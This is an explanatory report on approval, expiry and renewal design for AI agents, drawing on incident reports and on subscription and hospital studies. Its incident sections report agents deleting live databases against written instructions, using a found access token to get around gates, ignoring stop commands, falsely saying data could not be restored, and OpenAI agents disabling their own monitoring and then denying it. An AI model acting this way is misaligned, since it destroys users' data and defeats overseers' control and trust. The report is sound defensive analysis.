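In their September 2026 survey of authorization designs, Surapani and colleagues point out that expiry dates don't take the task into account. A six-month permission for a two-week job stays valid long after the job is done, while a one-hour permission can run out mid-job, leaving the person to approve the rest without being reminded what the job was for. They suggest also tracking whether the task is finished, how many times the agent has acted, and when the system last checked the policy. None of the three typical set-ups they examined tied permission to the state of the task.

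They warn that frequent renewal leads to fatigue and broad standing approvals. But if the system asks too rarely, old permissions stay in force after the reasons for them no longer apply. They offer no formula for the right interval and call the problem unresolved.

A rough calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose an approval goes stale at a random moment, the bookkeeper gets a renewal question every *T* months, and each time she has an independent chance *c* of noticing the problem. If she otherwise clicks "Renew", the stale approval lasts on average

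*T* × (1/*c* − 1/2) months.

If a person reviews an approval twice a year and always notices when it no longer fits the action, the outdated approval lasts three months on average. If they are asked about it every month but notice only 13.6% of the time, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, it lasts almost seven months. Monthly questions end outdated approvals sooner than a perfect twice-yearly review only if the person notices at least 29% of the time.

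Nobody has measured how the chance of noticing falls as renewal questions become more frequent, and people may take a monthly question much more seriously than a prompt that interrupts coding. The calculation also assumes that she always answers, so it leaves out the effect of whether an unanswered approval lapses or renews automatically.

Commit-time authorization can ease the trade-off, because a failed check is a good time to ask her again. If the supplier's account has changed since Monday, the system can hold the payment and show her the old and new numbers; otherwise, it need not disturb her. She would get fewer questions, each for a specific reason, and longer intervals between general renewals would be less risky. General renewals would still be necessary for changes that software can't detect.

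Surapani and colleagues also propose a test of whether a person can actually withdraw permission. A user lets an agent query a database for an hour, then revokes the task after 45 minutes. Queries before then should succeed, a query at minute 50 should fail even if the agent still has its old credentials, and the system needs a rule for any query still running when the task is revoked. They have not run this test on any product, but a company could easily try it on a scheduled agent before relying on the "cancel" button.

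### A valid approval can still be a bad decision

All of these checks establish that an approval is current and fits the action, but they cannot establish that the person was right to give it. Shu makes this limit explicit by defining an action as invalid when the current state no longer authorizes it, whether or not the plan was good.

If the dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers approved had been real and had run immediately, exactly as shown, a commit-time check would have allowed every one, because the approvals would still have been valid and nothing would have changed since they were given.

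According to Surapani and colleagues, a digital signature can prove that the holder of a key delegated some authority, but not that a human understood and intended what followed. They argue that more cryptography cannot close this gap, which is widest when a person approves a general goal and a model chooses the steps.

The forged email in the bookkeeper's example could therefore pass every check. Once the agent has copied the false bank details into its records, her approval on Friday is live, the account matches the records, and the payment is the one she saw. The firm could require someone to confirm new bank details by phone, and the software could refuse to pay until a confirmation was on file. But the software still could not check whether the call went to the supplier's usual number or the one in the forged email.

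## Incident reports

An incident report, unlike a security advisory, starts from a loss or a scare and works back to the cause. In two of the best-known cases, the owner had told the agent in writing to ask before acting, but no approval gate seems to have enforced that instruction.

### 290 reports of misused files

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of coding agents misusing their access to files. ("YOLO mode" is a nickname for running an agent with approval prompts off.) They took 205 of the reports from GitHub issues, the public pages where users describe problems with software, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. They excluded duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action.

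Only 158 of the reports describe confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate a way to attack an agent, and 83 describe a weakness with no demonstrated damage. The collection also includes requests for new features and complaints that an agent asks for approval too often.

The researchers read 100 reports and drew up a set of labels for the causes. An AI agent then labelled all 290 reports, and the researchers reviewed its work and refined the definitions. They do not report how often the agent's labels matched their own.

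| Cause | Reports (of 290) |
|---|---|
| The model chose a wrong action | 130 |
| The model did not follow the user's instructions | 56 |
| The model followed an attacker's hidden instructions | 21 |
| A guardrail failed, such as a filter on commands | 147 |
| Fixed permissions were too loose or too strict | 130 |
| The action ran on automatic approval | 80 |
| The prompt did not show what the action would do | 31 |

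The counts add up to 595, about two per report, because a report can have several causes. For example, a report counts in three rows if the agent misread a request, a filter missed the resulting command and the user had turned prompts off. Problems with human review, which the last two rows cover, contributed to 105 reports. Those rows add up to 111 (80 plus 31), so six reports must have had both problems.

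Better review would not necessarily have prevented 105 losses, because some of these cases probably involved no loss and a better filter might have been enough in others.

Users often turned on automatic approval to get a small job done. One user of Google's Gemini agent clicked "allow always" while installing a software package, and the agent then deleted the contents of the user's documents, downloads and desktop folders. A Cursor user switched off delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and it later deleted 90% of the project. In a third case, Claude Code repeatedly deleted configuration files while the user approved each prompt without reading it.

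Some of the prompts left out information the reviewer needed, so reading them more carefully would not have helped. One Codex prompt showed only the first of several commands that would run together. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py` shows the whole command, but the script can contain anything, so the reviewer would have to open it to know what she was approving.

### Why the reports give no failure rate

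People write a report after something goes wrong, and nobody counts the sessions in which nothing did. The collection has 97 reports about Claude Code and 28 about Copilot, another coding agent. If Claude Code had run 10 million sessions in the period the reports cover and Copilot 1 million, Copilot would have had almost three times Claude Code's rate of reports per session. If both had run the same number of sessions, Claude Code's rate would have been more than three times Copilot's.

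It is equally hard to tell from the 80 reports, which make up 28% of the collection, how dangerous automatic approval is. If a quarter of all sessions run without prompts, as Anthropic's records suggest for Claude Code, 28% would be roughly the expected share even if prompts prevented nothing. If only 5% of sessions do, automatic approval appears in the collection more than five times as often as its share of sessions would predict.

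The severity figures have a similar problem. Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases involved harm that nobody could fully undo, 29% took substantial work to repair and 31% were easy to fix. People seldom write about mistakes they can fix in seconds, so the share of permanent losses is probably lower in ordinary use.

SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes an October 2026 test in which researchers at Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon universities counted every attempt, which is necessary to calculate a failure rate. Agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of runs. This rate is for test tasks, and an agent can exceed its authority without damaging anything.

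### Replit and the code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the agent still deleted his live database. It held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to Dhaka Stream.

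Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). SFist (2025) quotes another instruction, to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". Both were written instructions to the model, and apparently no software enforced them.

If Replit had removed the agent's write access to the live database when the freeze began, the agent could not have deleted the data, whatever commands it issued. An approval gate on database commands would also have given Lemkin a chance to refuse, though after nine days of working with the agent he might have approved the deletion without checking it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent in development deleting production data "should never be possible", which suggests that the service had not properly separated development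 from production.

The agent told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data. But Replit had backups and recovered it, according to a press article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The Stack notes that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that covered database changes. Lemkin seems to have believed the agent at first. An approval prompt could mislead people in the same way if it relied on the agent to say whether an action was reversible.

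### An instruction that disappeared

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her real inbox and told it "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026). It deleted more than 200 emails, according to TechBriefly (2026). She had previously used it for weeks on a small test inbox, where it suggested which emails to archive or delete and waited for her answer.

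According to Yue, the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session gets too long, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary. The summary left out her instruction. The weeks of testing could not have revealed this problem because the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction. Someone who tests a scheduled task once by hand, as OpenAI and Anthropic recommend, could miss it too.

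Her screenshots show that she asked the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing and told it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03, but it kept running commands. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her as saying that it stopped only when she killed all its processes. A stop command sent to the agent only as a message is therefore also an instruction that the agent may not follow.

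When Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her rule, it replied that it did and had violated it, according to SmarterArticles. This contradicts her explanation that the agent had lost the instruction. Her explanation is more plausible. The agent's reply is poor evidence of the cause, because a model can produce an apology that fits the question without any record of why it acted.

The commands in the screenshots moved emails to the trash, where mail services usually keep them for a while, so Yue could probably have recovered them.

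### The difference between an instruction and a gate

An instruction to ask for approval is part of the text that the model reads before it chooses its next action. It works only if it is still in that text, the model gives it enough weight, and the model recognises that it covers the current action. In 38 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the model ignored an instruction, and in 28 the instruction had dropped out of its input. Some reports involved both. A better model might ignore fewer instructions, but it still could not follow one that was missing from its input.

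Compaction does not affect an approval gate, because the rule that deletions need approval is in the program that holds the tool call, not in the conversation. If OpenClaw's software had required Yue to confirm every command that trashed an email, it would have stopped at the first one until Yue responded.

Confirming more than 200 deletions one at a time would have risked approval fatigue, though. Read-only access would have suited her request better, since she had asked only for a list of suggestions. The agent could still have written the list, and she could have allowed the deletions after reading it.

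The bookkeeper could make the same mistake with her Friday payments. An instruction in her saved prompt, such as "ask me before paying a new account", may work for months and then fail the week a supplier sends a 300-page attachment. The attachment's length wouldn't matter if the bank required a code from her phone before paying a new account.

Safeguards built into software also have to be protected from tampering by the agent. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them then denied having done so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

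### Gates that the agent went around

An approval gate helps only if every route to the action passes through it. On April 24, 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental companies. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, had been working in the company's test environment. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database. The agent found an access token, a kind of password for programs, on the user's machine and used it to send Railway a deletion command.

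The agent deleted the data through Railway's API, which erased it immediately, whereas a person deleting it through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it. PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, complained that a single API call could wipe the data and its backups without any confirmation, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*.

The token was in effect a standing approval for everything in the account. A token limited to the test environment would have prevented the deletion. Railway offered narrower tokens, but Abdelwahab admits that the setup process did not make clear which to choose.

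The deletion also made the backups look unavailable to the customer. Railway kept separate disaster-recovery copies elsewhere, and it recovered all the data. The outage still lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its programming interface. With that delay, the agent could still have sent the command, but PocketOS could have undone it as soon as someone noticed.

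In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, which caused a 13-hour outage of a cost-tracking service in part of mainland China. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026) reports that Kiro normally needs sign-off from two people to push changes, but the engineer operating it had broader permissions than expected, which let Kiro bypass that requirement.

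Amazon disputes that AI was to blame and says the same misconfigured role could have caused trouble with any tool or manual action. That is a fair point about the role, but it is also a reason to give an agent narrower permissions than the engineer who runs it, so that one mistake in the engineer's settings does not remove the approval requirement for both. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

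Alexey Grigorev, who runs an online course platform, was using Terraform, a tool that creates and removes servers and databases. Terraform normally prints a plan of what it will change, then applies the plan in a second step. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev explains that he let Claude Code run both steps and left the review to the agent instead of going through the plan himself.

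Fortune (2026) reports that a set-up mistake on a new laptop had left the software unable to distinguish real systems from those that were safe to delete. The agent erased the live site, including a database with years of course data. The recovery snapshots were also deleted, according to Tom's Hardware, though Grigorev eventually got the database back. He could have seen the deletions listed if he had read the plan before the second step. Deletion protection on the database would have kept it safe even if he had only skimmed the plan.

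### Undoing damage before it becomes permanent

Railway's delay lets a person decide after the agent has acted but before the loss becomes permanent. YoloFS, a similar system for files built by Zhong and colleagues, keeps the original files unchanged and holds the agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. It can also prompt the user for approval before the agent opens a sensitive file, since a password leak can't be undone. If the user doesn't respond in time, it refuses access.

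Researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. After each command, YoloFS showed Claude Code which files had changed, and in eight tasks the agent noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the agent took the changes for normal behaviour, and YoloFS held them for the user to reject. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS interrupted the user an average of 0.4 times per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone.

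A program answered the prompts in these tests, so the tests do not show whether a person would have rejected the three remaining changes. A user who finds a long list of edits at the end of a session could accept them as carelessly as she approves prompts. The method also works only while the effects stay on the machine, so it could restore the bookkeeper's supplier records but could not reverse a payment that had left the bank.

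### When nobody is watching

None of these named incidents began with a scheduled run, and none of Zhong and colleagues' one-line summaries of their 290 reports mentions one. Scheduled agents may cause fewer accidents, or people may have used them less during those two years. A few reports involve agents working unattended. In one, Claude Code deleted the output of an 11-hour image-recognition job and restarted the job while the user was asleep. In another, Codex, running in an automatic mode, deleted personal photos over two days despite a written rule to delete only inside the project folder. An approval gate would have stopped the photo deletions on the first day, but the agent would then have waited until somebody answered.

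Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a case from October 2026. Sources told the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet that an agent with access to a production server deleted the finished season of a competition show. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and instead blamed "the human factor". The backup had failed, so the producers had to re-edit the season from the surviving raw footage. It isn't known what the agent's job was or whether anyone had to approve its actions, so the case is better evidence about backups than about approval gates.

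### The actions that a gate stopped

Reports like these can show how a gate fails. They can identify the token, the missing line in a prompt or the setting someone changed months earlier, none of which would appear in an approval rate. A company could use them as a checklist before giving an agent access to anything valuable.

Incident reports rarely record the times an approval gate worked. One of the 290 reports does. In that case, a user asked Copilot to move a file, Copilot proposed deleting the whole folder, and the permission prompt prevented it. Most people who refuse a bad command probably carry on working without reporting it. If one product's agents attempt 1,000 destructive actions and its gate stops 900, while another's attempt 100 and its gate stops none, both products leave 100 losses to report, and the two gates look equally ineffective in the reports.

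Reports also miss harm that nobody has noticed. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI rated two incidents as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later. A deleted database takes a website down within seconds, but a copied password or a small payment to the wrong account may never be noticed. The published cases therefore probably overrepresent dramatic deletions relative to quiet mistakes, which a recurring task could repeat every week.

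## Subscription studies of lapse and auto-renew defaults

A recurring task that its owner no longer wants can keep running for months. An expiry date should stop such a task, but nobody seems to have compared agent tasks that lapse with ones that renew automatically. Economists have made the comparison for subscriptions, which people keep paying for after they lose interest. The two best studies examine what happens when a subscription continues only if the subscriber does something.

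### New payment cards at ten services

In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) used records from a large American payment card network to follow subscribers to ten services, including entertainment, security and newspapers. All ten bill monthly and renew by default. When a bank replaces an expired or missing card, the subscriber usually has to give the service the new details, so doing nothing ends the subscription instead of continuing it. Cards expire whether or not their owners still want the service, so a replacement works much like an experiment on the default.

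The study covers 635,021 subscriptions in which the card changed 6, 12 or 18 months after sign-up. In ordinary months, the services lost an average of 2% of their original subscribers. Around a card change, they lost 8% a month for two months. The records don't give the exact date of the change, so the drop is spread over both months. One service's monthly loss rose from 1% to 15%, while another's rose only from 3% to 5%.

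Some people might have moved their subscriptions to a different card while they waited for the new one, so Einav and colleagues checked other spending on the same accounts. Purchases of groceries and petrol returned to their old level. Most people evidently kept using the account, though a few may have moved only their subscriptions.

The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Inactive Consumers in Subscription Markets* (2022) reports a similar result from about 117,000 subscriptions to 1,225 services. Subscribers whose card payment failed had to enter new details or lose the subscription, and they were 70% more likely to let it end. After 1,000 days, 14% of the subscriptions with a failed payment were still running, compared with 32% of the others. Money problems might cause both failed payments and cancellations, which would exaggerate the effect. But in a separate survey, only 7%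 of people whose card had been rejected gave a financial reason such as an overdraft, and poorer households reported no more rejections than richer ones.

### Inattention or the trouble of cancelling

Einav and colleagues built two models of why people had not cancelled earlier. In the inattention model, a subscriber's net value from the service is what it is worth to her minus its price. This value starts above zero and drifts up or down from month to month. Each month she has a chance λ of thinking about the subscription. If she thinks about it and the net value is below zero, she cancels. Otherwise, she pays for another month. When her card changes, λ is 1 because she has to decide whether to enter the new details.

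The researchers chose the value of λ that best reproduced each service's loss of subscribers over time. The more departures rise above their ordinary monthly level when cards change, the lower λ must be, because subscribers who wanted to leave have been building up. The average estimate was 0.18, so a subscriber who would rather not be paying has about an 18% chance each month of noticing. The estimates ranged from 0.045 to 0.50 across services.

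In the switching-cost model, subscribers are fully attentive every month, but acting takes effort. Suppose a service costs $10 a month and a subscriber would pay $3 to avoid the effort. In an ordinary month she has to act to cancel, so she leaves only if the service is worth less than $7 to her. When her card changes she has to act to renew, so she stays only if it is worth more than $13. A subscriber who values the service at $12 would then leave, even though it is worth more to her than its price.

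The inattention and switching-cost models both produce a sharp drop when cards change, and the card data cannot show which is right. The two models fit about equally well for five services, and inattention fits slightly better for the other five. Einav and colleagues think inattention probably matters more. For three services, the switching-cost model works only if the effort is equivalent to at least three times what the average new subscriber gains from the service, which is implausible for a short chore. In *Discussion*, a commentary on the study, Strulov-Shlain agrees that data like these can hardly separate the two causes, and adds that switching costs must play some part.

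Cancelling a scheduled agent usually takes a click or two once the owner has found the right page, so here too inattention is probably a larger problem than the effort of cancelling. The owner may still have to remember which program the task runs in.

The researchers then asked how much subscriber inertia increases a service's revenue. The table shows the average increase for the ten services if a rule required subscribers to renew actively at various intervals.

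| Active renewal required | Extra revenue, inattention model | Extra revenue, switching-cost model |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 87% | 120% |
| Every 24 months | 80% | 110% |
| Every 12 months | 67% | 92% |
| Every 6 months | 49% | 63% |
| Every 3 months | 28% | 30% |
| Every month | 0% | 0% |

Einav and colleagues calculate that a choice every six months would remove 45% of the extra revenue due to inattention (44% using the rounded averages in the table), while a yearly choice would remove 23%. A monthly choice would remove all of it, but Einav told Fortune (2023) that going through 15 subscriptions on the first of every month would be annoying and that people have other things to do.

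All of these figures assume the same subscribers and prices. If people knew a subscription would end by itself, more might sign up, and the service might charge a different price. The card study could not test this because it began with people who had already subscribed.

### A newspaper that randomized the default

*Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia* (Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain, 2026) reports an experiment on about 1.4 million readers who reached the paywall of a large European newspaper's website between May and August 2018. Each reader received a randomly chosen trial offer. Some trials became paid subscriptions unless the reader cancelled, and others ended unless the reader renewed. The trials also varied in length (two or four weeks) and price (free or €0.99). After the trial, a subscription cost €19.99 a month for two months and €34.99 a month after that. The researchers followed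 subscriptions until April 2020.

During the trial period, about 3.5 in 1,000 readers took out some kind of subscription if the newspaper had offered them a trial that would end automatically, compared with about 2.3 in 1,000, or 35% fewer, if it had offered one that would renew. In the first months after the trials, readers who had been offered the auto-renewing trial were still subscribed on 20% to 38% more days, because those who had accepted it tended to stay. The gap then shrank, and after about a year it reversed.

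Many of the people who stayed subscribed under auto-renewal were not reading. Among people who took the two-week €0.99 trial, 85 of 182 (47%) were still subscribed in the following fortnight if it renewed automatically, compared with 75 of 475 (16%) if it did not. Fewer than half of the 85 visited the website in that fortnight, compared with 91% of the 75. Because these people had chosen to take the trial, the groups were no longer strictly comparable.

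Miller and colleagues estimate that an inert subscriber who wants to leave has an 81–85% chance each month of failing to cancel, and so a 15–19% chance of cancelling. This is close to the 18% from the card study, although the two studies used different methods. The match is partly luck, because the American card figure is an average over all subscribers, while the European newspaper figure covers only inert ones, roughly half of readers. Cancelling the newspaper also meant phoning, writing or using a contact page, so some of the delay may have come from reluctance to do this.

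### Most inert readers saw the problem coming

The auto-renewal default put off a third of the readers who would otherwise have subscribed. It should hardly have affected how many accepted a trial if they had all expected to cancel on time, so many must have expected not to. Miller and colleagues estimate that 83–92% of inert people know they are inert. These people accept an auto-renewing trial only if it is worth the risk of paying for longer than they want.

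This estimate depends on the model more than the 35% does. A reader might also refuse because she dislikes phoning to cancel, or because the offer makes her trust the newspaper less. The model includes both reasons, but their estimated effects are small, at about 22 cents for the effort of cancelling and 3 cents a month for resentment. There is still some evidence of resentment, because long after the trials, when everyone faced the same contracts, readers who had seen the auto-renewing offer were less likely to subscribe.

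Auto-renewal reduced the number of people who ever subscribed by 23%. It brought in more money at first, but by month 16 the difference in total revenue was no longer statistically significant. Companies that sell agents might likewise find that more people start a recurring task if it ends by itself.

The readers also had a clear choice. When the researchers showed the offers to 101 online workers, 98 correctly identified which ones would renew. A bookkeeper who knows she will forget about a task can likewise protect herself by refusing it or giving it an end date, but only if she knows what will happen if she does nothing. That is hard to tell when the maker states no expiry.

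People who foresee their own inertia avoid subscribing, so those who don't are overrepresented among subscribers. In the newspaper model, people who don't foresee their inertia are 4% of readers but up to 20% of those paying full price in the first months after an auto-renewing trial. The same may happen with agents if careful owners set end dates, since the tasks left running without one will belong disproportionately to people who don't check.

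### Reminders, forced choices and lapses

In an interview with Michigan Public (2023), Mahoney argued that a periodic reminder, perhaps every six months, could help cut unwanted payments in half. The calculation in the card study assumes a much stronger remedy, in which every subscriber is fully attentive on the renewal date and the subscription ends unless she renews it. A reminder would do less because she can delete it unread.

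A reminder notifies the owner that a task is still running, and the task continues if she ignores it. A forced choice requires her to answer yes or no before she can do something else, such as open the program. A lapse ends the task if she does not answer. Designers can combine these, and the table shows what each does by itself.

| Remedy | If the owner never sees it | If she clicks without thinking |
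|---|---|---|
| Reminder | The task continues | The task continues |
| Forced choice | The task continues, unless another rule stops it | Usually continues, if "renew" is the easier answer |
| Lapse | The task ends | The task continues if she clicks "renew" |

Of the three, only a lapse works when the owner is absent, for instance because she has left the firm. None of them does much about an owner who clicks "renew" without thinking.

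The subscription studies show little of that reflex. People with a new payment card had to find it and type in its details, which gave them time to consider whether the service was worth it. The newspaper made renewal easy, but it asked at a useful moment. It emailed a one-click link about five days before the trial ended, sent several more emails if the reader did not respond, and asked again when she next reached the paywall. A reader at the paywall is trying to read something, so she has a reason to want the subscription back.

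A "Renew" button in an agent's settings has neither feature. Requiring the owner to restate something could add the first, as the payroll director at Terminal 3 has to state the maximum total transfer each month. But as in the switching-cost model, some people would let a useful task end to avoid the form.

### An unwanted monthly task

The 0.18 estimate can be applied to agents as a rough illustration, though neither study did this. Suppose the bookkeeper's firm has just sold its printer, but its agent still orders toner on the first of every month. After each order, the bookkeeper has an independent 0.18 chance of noticing and cancelling the task.

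Under an auto-renew default, the first unwanted order certainly happens. The second happens if she misses the first, which has a chance of 0.82. The third happens if she misses two in a row, with a chance of 0.82², and so on. The average number of unwanted orders is the sum of these chances:

1 + 0.82 + 0.82² + 0.82³ + … = 1/(1 − 0.82) = 1/0.18 = 5.6.

Now suppose the task lapses after six orders and nobody renews it. The sum stops at the sixth term:

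1 + 0.82 + … + 0.82⁵ = (1 − 0.82⁶)/0.18 = (1 − 0.304)/0.18 = 3.9.

The lapse prevents an average of only 1.7 unwanted orders, because she would probably have cancelled the task before the sixth order anyway. The chance that she misses all six is 30%.

Suppose instead that the system asks her after the sixth order whether to renew, and that people approve 90% of unwanted renewals by reflex. Let *E* be the average number of unwanted orders. The first six-month period contributes 3.87 of them. The task then starts another period just like the first if she has missed all six orders (0.304) and approves the renewal (0.9), which has a chance of 0.274. So

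*E* = 3.87 + 0.274 × *E*, which gives *E* = 3.87/(1 − 0.274) = 5.3.

If she approves an unwanted renewal 90% of the time, the renewal question prevents about 0.2 orders on average, compared with 1.7 when the task ended without asking. If she caught the unwanted renewal 13.6% of the time, as Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, an average of 5.2 unwanted orders would still be placed. A plain reminder after the sixth order would prevent more orders than the renewal question does at 90% approval if it raised her chance of noticing that month from 18% to more than 26%.

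The result also depends on how often she notices without help. The table uses the card study's highest and lowest estimates, and adds an owner who never looks.

| Chance of noticing after each run | Auto-renewal | Lapse after six runs, never renewed | Question after every six runs, 90% approved by reflex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.18 | 5.6 | 3.9 | 5.3 |
| 0.045 | 22.2 | 5.4 | 16.9 |
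| 0 | No limit | 6.0 | 60.0 |

Having a scheduled task lapse unless its owner renews it helps a great deal when the owner never checks the task, but adds almost nothing when the owner is attentive. Even if owners answer renewal questions badly, asking them eventually stops a task that would otherwise run indefinitely.

Using the average chance of noticing, 0.18, makes auto-renewal look better than it was for most of the ten services. Six of them had lower estimates, and the delay grows disproportionately as that chance falls. Calculating the delay for each service and then averaging gives 8.6 months of unwanted payments, compared with 5.6 months using the single average.

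The calculation also counts each run as one chance to notice, which suits a monthly task. If the agent placed an order every day but the bookkeeper checked only the monthly statement, the same chances of noticing would apply only once a month. Auto-renewal would then allow an average of about 167 unwanted orders, and a six-month lapse about 116. A frequent task needs a shorter expiry, such as Claude Code's seven-day limit on session loops, or a cap on the number of runs.

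### Harm that sends no bill

Subscribers see a monthly charge on their statement with the company's name beside it, which helps them notice the subscription. An agent task may add nothing to the owner's bill if she pays a flat fee, and a list of past runs may show only that each one "succeeded". If 18% is the rate at which people notice something that costs them money, the rate could be far lower for an agent that copies customer records to the wrong folder every night. It could also be higher for some tasks. If an agent sends an embarrassing message to a client, the owner will probably hear about it the same day.

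The size of the loss also differs. A forgotten newspaper subscription costs €34.99 a month, so the number of unwanted months is a good measure of the harm. An agent might run harmlessly for five months and lose $50,000 in the sixth, or it might lose that much in the first month, before any expiry date.

A more basic difference is that the subscription studies concern things people no longer want, while the owner of a harmful agent task may want it very much. Asking "Do you still want this?" is a good way to catch unwanted subscriptions but a poor way to catch fraud. For example, a bookkeeper wants her suppliers paid every Friday. If a forged email has changed one supplier's account number, she will renew the task in good faith and the payments to the fraudster will continue.

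### When a lapse stops useful work

A lapse can also end a subscription that someone wanted. Einav and colleagues found that about 20% of the accounts recorded as having left a service came back within the 25-month study. That figure covers people who left at any time, including those who cancelled on purpose and changed their minds, so it doesn't measure how many lapsed by mistake.

The net damage from a lapse default depends on how well people answer the renewal question. Suppose 100 agent tasks reach their expiry date, of which 90 are useful and 10 are unwanted. If 90% of owners click "renew" without thinking and 10% never see the question, nine useful tasks and one unwanted task end. If owners have a 0.18 chance of noticing an unwanted task each time it runs, it would run another 5.6 times on average if it continued by default, so the lapse prevents about six unwanted runs. If the owners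 who see the question answer it correctly, the same nine useful tasks end, but all ten unwanted tasks end too, which prevents about 56 runs.

Whether either trade is worthwhile depends on what the tasks do. If the Friday payments stop, a supplier will phone within a week or two and the bookkeeper can restart them, perhaps with a late fee. But the firm may not notice that a nightly backup has stopped until it needs the backup. The program should notify more than one person when such a task ends, and keep the task's settings so that it can be restarted quickly.

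Einav and colleagues suggest a narrower rule for digital services, which would require active renewal only from customers who have not used their accounts for some time. This would reach the people most likely to decline without bothering regular users. An agent could follow a similar rule by asking for renewal when nobody has opened its last few reports. Payments and orders have no reports to open, so they would need a different sign of disuse. For the toner order, the sign could be that the printer's page count has not risen since the last order.

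## Renewal requirements in hospitals, surveillance and account access

Subscribers make their own renewal decisions and pay the bill, but institutions often give the decision to someone else. A doctor decides whether a patient's catheter stays in, a judge decides whether the police may keep listening to a phone, and a manager decides whether an employee keeps her access to the payroll system. Someone who renews an agent's task for a firm is in a similar position, because a bad renewal may mostly hurt customers or colleagues.

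### Catheters that come out unless someone justifies them

Staff can easily leave a urinary catheter, a tube that drains the bladder, in place after the patient stops needing it, and infection becomes more likely the longer it stays. Some hospitals use reminders to alert a doctor or nurse that the catheter is still there. Others use stop orders, which, unlike reminders, are lapse defaults because the nurse must remove the catheter unless the patient meets a condition on a written list, such as a blocked bladder.

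*Stop Orders to Reduce Inappropriate Urinary Catheterization in Hospitalized Patients* (Loeb et al., 2008) reports a randomized trial of 692 patients at three hospitals in Ontario. On average, patients with a stop order had a catheter for 1.34 fewer days than patients under usual care, and had 1.69 fewer days of unnecessary catheter use. Infection rates were similar, with about 19.0% of the stop-order group getting a urinary infection, compared with 20.2% of the usual-care group. The 95% confidence interval ran from about a third fewer infections to a third more, so the trial could have missed a useful benefit.

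The stop order set a deadline, but it also let a nurse act on written criteria without first getting a doctor to make a decision. Part of the effect may come from the nurse's ability to act, and a "Renew" button that goes to the same busy person as before would not reproduce that part.

Meddings and colleagues pooled evidence from 30 studies in a 2014 review and concluded that hospitals should use both reminders and stop orders, as *A Multicenter Study of Patient-Reported Infectious and Noninfectious Complications* notes. Stop orders modestly reduced the time patients spent with a catheter, and the effect was statistically clear. Reminders seemed to reduce it more, but the results varied so much between studies that chance could explain the reduction.

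For infections, the review combined the two methods and found a 53% lower rate, a figure repeated in the hospital guidance *Strategies to prevent catheter-associated urinary tract infections in acute-care hospitals*. Earlier removal probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because hospitals usually count infections per 1,000 catheter-days. Suppose 1,000 patients have catheters for five days each and 25 get infected, which is 5 infections per 1,000 catheter-days. If a stop order cuts the average to four days and each day is as risky as before, 20 patients get infected, but the rate is still 5 per 1,000. For the rate to halve, something else must have changed too, such as how carefully staff insert and clean the catheters.

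Hospitals tend to change several things at once. All 37 studies in *Optimising Interventions for Catheter-Associated Urinary Tract Infections (CAUTI)* combined several measures, always including staff education. In a hospital project described in *Summary of best evidence for CAUTI evidence-based nursing measures*, staff checked more often each day whether patients still needed their catheters, and infections fell, but staff also washed their hands more. Loeb's trial is smaller than this body of work but provides clearer evidence about stop orders, which reduced unnecessary catheter use but had an uncertain effect on infections.

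### Treatment that ends by mistake

A stop order can also end treatment the patient still needs. In Loeb's trial, staff had to reinsert the catheter in 8.6% of the patients with stop orders and 7.0% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Staff usually notice this mistake quickly, because a patient who cannot pass urine is in obvious discomfort.

Hospitals have also used automatic stop orders for drugs, where a mistake is harder to see. If a course of antibiotics ends on day seven because nobody renewed it, the nurse has no dose to give, and the patient may look well for another day or two. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American patient-safety organization, has warned that such orders can end treatment unintentionally. As with a lapsed nightly backup, nobody may notice in time that the treatment has stopped.

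### Wiretaps end every 30 days

Under US federal law, wiretap orders expire after at most 30 days unless a judge extends them. When investigators apply for an extension, they must tell the judge what the wiretap has produced so far, or give a reasonable explanation if it has produced nothing.

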